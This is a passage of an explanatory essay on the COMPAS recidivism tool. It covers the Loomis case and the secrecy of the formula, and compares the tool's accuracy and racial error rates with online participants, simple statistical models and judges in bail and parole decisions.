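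The comparison with COMPAS is imperfect, since outsiders have tested COMPAS's predictions and found them better than chance. Narayanan also concedes that it is hard to tell whether work on fairness delays deeper reforms, and he credits the movement with some real changes. British police, for instance, altered a risk tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

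Narayanan's argument supports and extends the third step of Sumpter's. He says that how far to correct a disparity is a question of values that requires political argument. He recalls his colleague Solon Barocas warning in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise, and would meet resistance once people recognised them as such. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law review article on COMPAS and similar tools, uses the term openly in its subtitle, "Affirmative Action in Algorithmic Criminal Sentencing". A legislature could debate a proposal like that in public, which would be harder if a company had built the same adjustment into a secret formula.

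### Loomis and the secret formula

Eric Loomis's case shows how little a defendant may be able to find out about how a risk score was produced. He was driving a car that had been the getaway vehicle in a drive-by shooting when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, detained him. The Isis' *Automated Injustice* (2019) recounts that he pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, and that a judge who had used his COMPAS assessment sentenced him to six years. Loomis did not know how the tool had weighed the information about him.

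Loomis appealed, arguing that the secrecy of COMPAS kept him from checking its accuracy, that it used data about groups to assess him, and that it took his sex into account. Equal error rates for Black and white defendants would have addressed none of these objections, which illustrates Narayanan's point.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS under certain conditions. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must explain what other factors support the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry written warnings to the judge that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately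 rates minority offenders as higher risk.

The court thought Loomis had enough opportunity to challenge the score because he could check the answers and criminal record used to calculate it. This is a weak safeguard because a defendant who finds a wrong answer can't show whether it moved the score by one point or by five. The warnings are also weak because they advise caution without specifying how far judges should discount a high score. It is also hard to see how a judge could consult a risk score at sentencing and ensure that it didn't affect the severity of the sentence.

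Under the European Union's AI Act, it also matters whether a score is used alone. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. It exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on facts about a person's involvement in a crime. A court that treated a score as one of several pieces of evidence might try to rely on that exemption.

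Rudin, Wang and Coker argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that the dispute over definitions of fairness has stagnated, and that transparency is more important and easier to achieve. To support this, they tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from its scores. They concluded that the score does not seem to depend on age in the linear way its maker had described. After subtracting their estimate of age's effect, they found no need to suppose that COMPAS depended on race other than through age and criminal history. That contradicts ProPublica's regression, which handled age differently.

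Because the formula is secret, this is also only an estimate. Researchers have spent years inferring what the company could have settled by publishing its calculations. The mathematics magazine Plus treats transparency as part of fairness because it lets people understand why they received a sentence. It also notes that COMPAS is not an AI system. Its formula is hidden because the company chose to hide it, not because it is technically complex. The commercial case for secrecy is weaker if a very simple public model predicts about as well, as some researchers have found.

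If the COMPAS formula were published, a defendant could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire and recalculate the score, and a county could examine the formula before agreeing to use it, though the fairness tests would still be incompatible.

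## Whether the algorithm judges better than people

A court that gave up risk scores would still have to guess who will reoffend, so the case against COMPAS depends partly on how well people make the same guess. In the 2018 interview with Uppsala University, Sumpter said that algorithms are "no better at this than some random person". He said studies show that algorithms and people are about equally reliable at predicting the future, but he did not name any.

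As a general claim about prediction, this was doubtful even in 2018 and is now out of date. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in 1954 that statistical prediction almost always beats unguided human judgement. John Monahan, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, says in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?* that scores of later studies have proved Meehl right. AI has also advanced a great deal since the interview, in which Sumpter ranked algorithms below an E. coli bacterium because the bacterium at least knows what food to look for. AI systems now outperform most people, and many specialists, at a wide range of judgement tasks.

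The narrower claim, that algorithms are no better than people at predicting reoffending, has held up better. Even a very capable model is limited to the information in the records, which may be of little use for predicting what a defendant will do over the next two years.

### Online participants against COMPAS

In January 2018 Julia Dressel, who had studied computer science at Dartmouth College, and her supervisor Hany Farid published *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. Route Fifty's headline about it, *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), is close to Sumpter's wording, though he may have had other work in mind.

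Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants at random from ProPublica's data and recruited 400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's age and sex, the charge and its seriousness, and the numbers of adult convictions, juvenile felonies and juvenile misdemeanours, but not race. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. They earned $1, plus a $5 bonus if they got more than 65% right.

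Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the participants' median accuracy as 62.8%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same defendants. Twenty people judged each defendant, so Dressel and Farid could also take the majority answer, which was right 67% of the time. The majority's lead over COMPAS was not statistically significant.

A defendant usually faces one judge rather than a vote of 20 people, so the individual figure is the fairer comparison. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the data and found that individuals' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%, which Bansak takes as a warning against relying on any one person. But with only 50 answers each, 400 equally skilled people would range from about 42% to 82% by chance alone.

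Despite their similar totals, the participants and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). If that figure refers to the majority answers, the majority and COMPAS were both right about roughly 507 people and both wrong about 185. The majority alone was right about 163, and COMPAS alone about 145. Around three in ten defendants would therefore have received a different label if the crowd had replaced the software.

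### The same errors by race

The participants made the same kind of errors that ProPublica had found in COMPAS. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that the false positive rate for both people and software was close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants. The descriptions the participants read did not mention race. In Dartmouth's *Julia Dressel ’17 and Research That Went Viral* (2018), Dressel explains that Black people in the United States are more likely to have a prior record, so a prediction that relies on prior records will rate them as higher risk more often. When a new group of participants also saw each defendant's race, the majority answer was right 66.5% of the time and the racial gap remained.

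The fairness tests would still conflict if judges replaced COMPAS, because Chouldechova's equation also applies to a judge's yes-or-no predictions. The conflict would be harder to see, because judges do not normally record a prediction for each defendant that outsiders could check two years later.

### Two facts instead of 137

Dressel and Farid also tested how little information a formula needs. They trained a logistic regression on the seven facts that the participants saw. This standard statistical model learns from past cases how much weight to give each fact. It was right 66.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A second version that used only age and the number of previous convictions roughly matched COMPAS in accuracy and errors by race. Route Fifty reports that Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who later tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula, had also matched its accuracy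 with a few simple rules.

Press coverage contrasted the two facts with the 137 items that COMPAS collects. A Wired report in the AI Incident Database includes equivant's reply that the tool uses only six of those items to predict reoffending. This makes the result less surprising, but a county that pays for a secret formula still gets about the same accuracy as it could get from two facts in an ordinary court file.

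Farid told Pacific Standard that neither people nor algorithms could get past 65% accuracy, however much data they had, and that this "suggests, but does not prove" that there is no more signal to find. The limit is approximate, since the majority vote reached 67%. The records may also account for some of it, because they miss crimes that led to no charge, so even a perfect forecast of behaviour would score below 100%.

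### When algorithms do better

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, reasonably objected that the experiment had made the task too easy for people. The participants saw only facts that are known to predict crime, whereas a judge must pick these out from victims' statements, lawyers' arguments and much else. They could also learn from their mistakes after every answer, which judges rarely can.

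Holsinger and colleagues also suggest that the $5 bonus may have led some participants to look up the best predictors of crime online. But that would support Dressel and Farid's case, because if a quick search is enough to match COMPAS, the tool adds little.

Bansak mainly criticized Dressel and Farid for comparing mostly yes-or-no answers, when courts use risk scores as probabilities. Bansak treated the share of the 20 participants who predicted reoffending as the crowd's probability, and found that the crowd was overconfident and its probabilities were less reliable than those from two statistical models. But this method makes overconfidence likely. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will answer yes, and the crowd's probability will be 100%.

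Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, avoided this problem by asking 645 participants for probabilities. They counted any answer above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. After repeating the original experiment and getting nearly the same result, they varied whether people received feedback, how common reoffending was, and how much information the descriptions contained. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the Broward County defendants.

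| | Any new arrest | New arrest for violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 48% | 11% |
| Participants with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| Participants without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |

Feedback made little difference when about half the defendants were arrested again. It mattered much more for predictions of violence, because participants without feedback greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the base rate. COMPAS's 89% accuracy for violence was no better than predicting that nobody would be arrested for it. The participants did worse than that even with feedback.

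For rare outcomes, it is more useful to ask whether a ranking puts the riskiest people first. Lin and colleagues tested this on two more sets of records, which included scores from a revised version of the Level of Service Inventory, the older tool Brennan had wanted to improve on. Some participants saw only basic facts such as age and past arrests, while others also saw details such as education, work and drug use.

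One set covered 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom later went back to prison. Participants who had the fuller descriptions but no feedback ranked these people by risk, and the riskier half of their ranking included 58% of those who went back. A random half would have included 50%. The riskier half included 74% when ranked by the Level of Service Inventory and 80% when ranked by the researchers' own model. In the other set, where 29% of people were arrested again, the figures were closer together, at 57% for the participants, 62% for the inventory and 66% for the model.

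When participants saw only the basic facts, they ranked people about as well as the statistical models did. The extra information improved the models' rankings, but participants failed to use it and their rankings hardly changed. The added information did not make participants' rankings any worse, although Lin and colleagues had expected people to cope badly with more complex information.

Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their experiment unrealistic. Farid told Scientific American that judges, prosecutors and parole boards gather a lot of information about people over the years and use it in their decisions. This is only a partial answer, because experience will not correct a judge's tendency to overestimate risk if the judge seldom hears what released defendants did next.

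Dressel's stronger reply is that courts should demand more accuracy from a tool that can help keep someone in jail for weeks before trial. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time and the Level of Service Inventory about 70%. But if a court rejects a score as too inaccurate and still detains people because of their risk, it has to rely on a judge's prediction, which may well be less accurate.

Sumpter's comparison with "some random person" is therefore about right for COMPAS and reoffending in general, if the person is given a few relevant facts. It is wrong when the outcome is rare and nobody corrects the person's mistakes, or when there is a lot of useful information to combine, and these conditions are common in court.

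The comparison also matters for what courts allow as evidence. An American court can exclude expert testimony that amounts to common sense, and several commentators have cited Dressel and Farid to argue that risk tools are no more accurate than laypeople. *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* argues in response that a valid assessment can correct the widespread belief that people who were recently violent will probably be violent again. Most are not violent again, and the overestimates in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggest that telling people the base rate is not enough to correct this error.

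### Judges against algorithms

None of these participants were judges. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which risk tools predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. Comparing an algorithm with real bail decisions is harder, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and three other researchers found a way around this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of several hundred thousand bail cases in New York City. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges were much stricter than others. The researchers started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because the outcomes were known. They then had an algorithm choose additional defendants to jail from this group until its jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges.

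The algorithm predicted whether defendants would fail to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. The researchers estimated that it could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people without increasing missed dates. The judges had been releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

This is much stronger evidence against Sumpter's claim than any experiment with online participants, because professionals made the decisions in real cases. But it is still a simulation, and the researchers built the algorithm for the purpose, so the result does not show that COMPAS would do as well.

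### Judges who see a score

Courts usually show a score to a judge, who then makes the decision. An accurate score will not help if the judge ignores it, and it could do harm if the judge follows it only for some defendants.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gave a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of cases. Imai and colleagues reported in 2023 that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate.

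That is nearly the opposite of the New York result, perhaps because the algorithms were different. The New York researchers trained theirs on a huge number of local cases, while the Public Safety Assessment adds up points for a handful of facts. The tests differed too. In New York the algorithm had to match the judges' jailing rate, but in Dane County the score came with fixed recommendations, which could be less accurate simply because they were too strict or too lenient.

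In another experiment on Mechanical Turk, participants saw a risk tool's prediction before making their own and still did worse than the tool. They could not judge the tool's accuracy or their own. Using the tool also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants.

Results in Pennsylvania were more encouraging. Chicago Booth Review's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?* describes how the state's parole board began consulting computer forecasts in 2013, each with a note on how reliable it was. Richard Berk of the University of Pennsylvania, who developed the tool, found that reoffending among parolees then fell significantly, especially for violent crime. But nobody randomised the use of the forecasts, so other changes over the same years could have contributed to the fall.

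The board stopped using the forecasts in late 2019, after an analysis by the state's corrections department raised concerns about racial bias. Berk replied that the department had misread the results, because Black and white parolees were rearrested at comparable rates. His defence resembles Northpointe's, since it compares people who received the same decision. It does not show whether Black and white prisoners who would have stayed out of trouble were equally likely to get parole, which is closer to what ProPublica asked about COMPAS.
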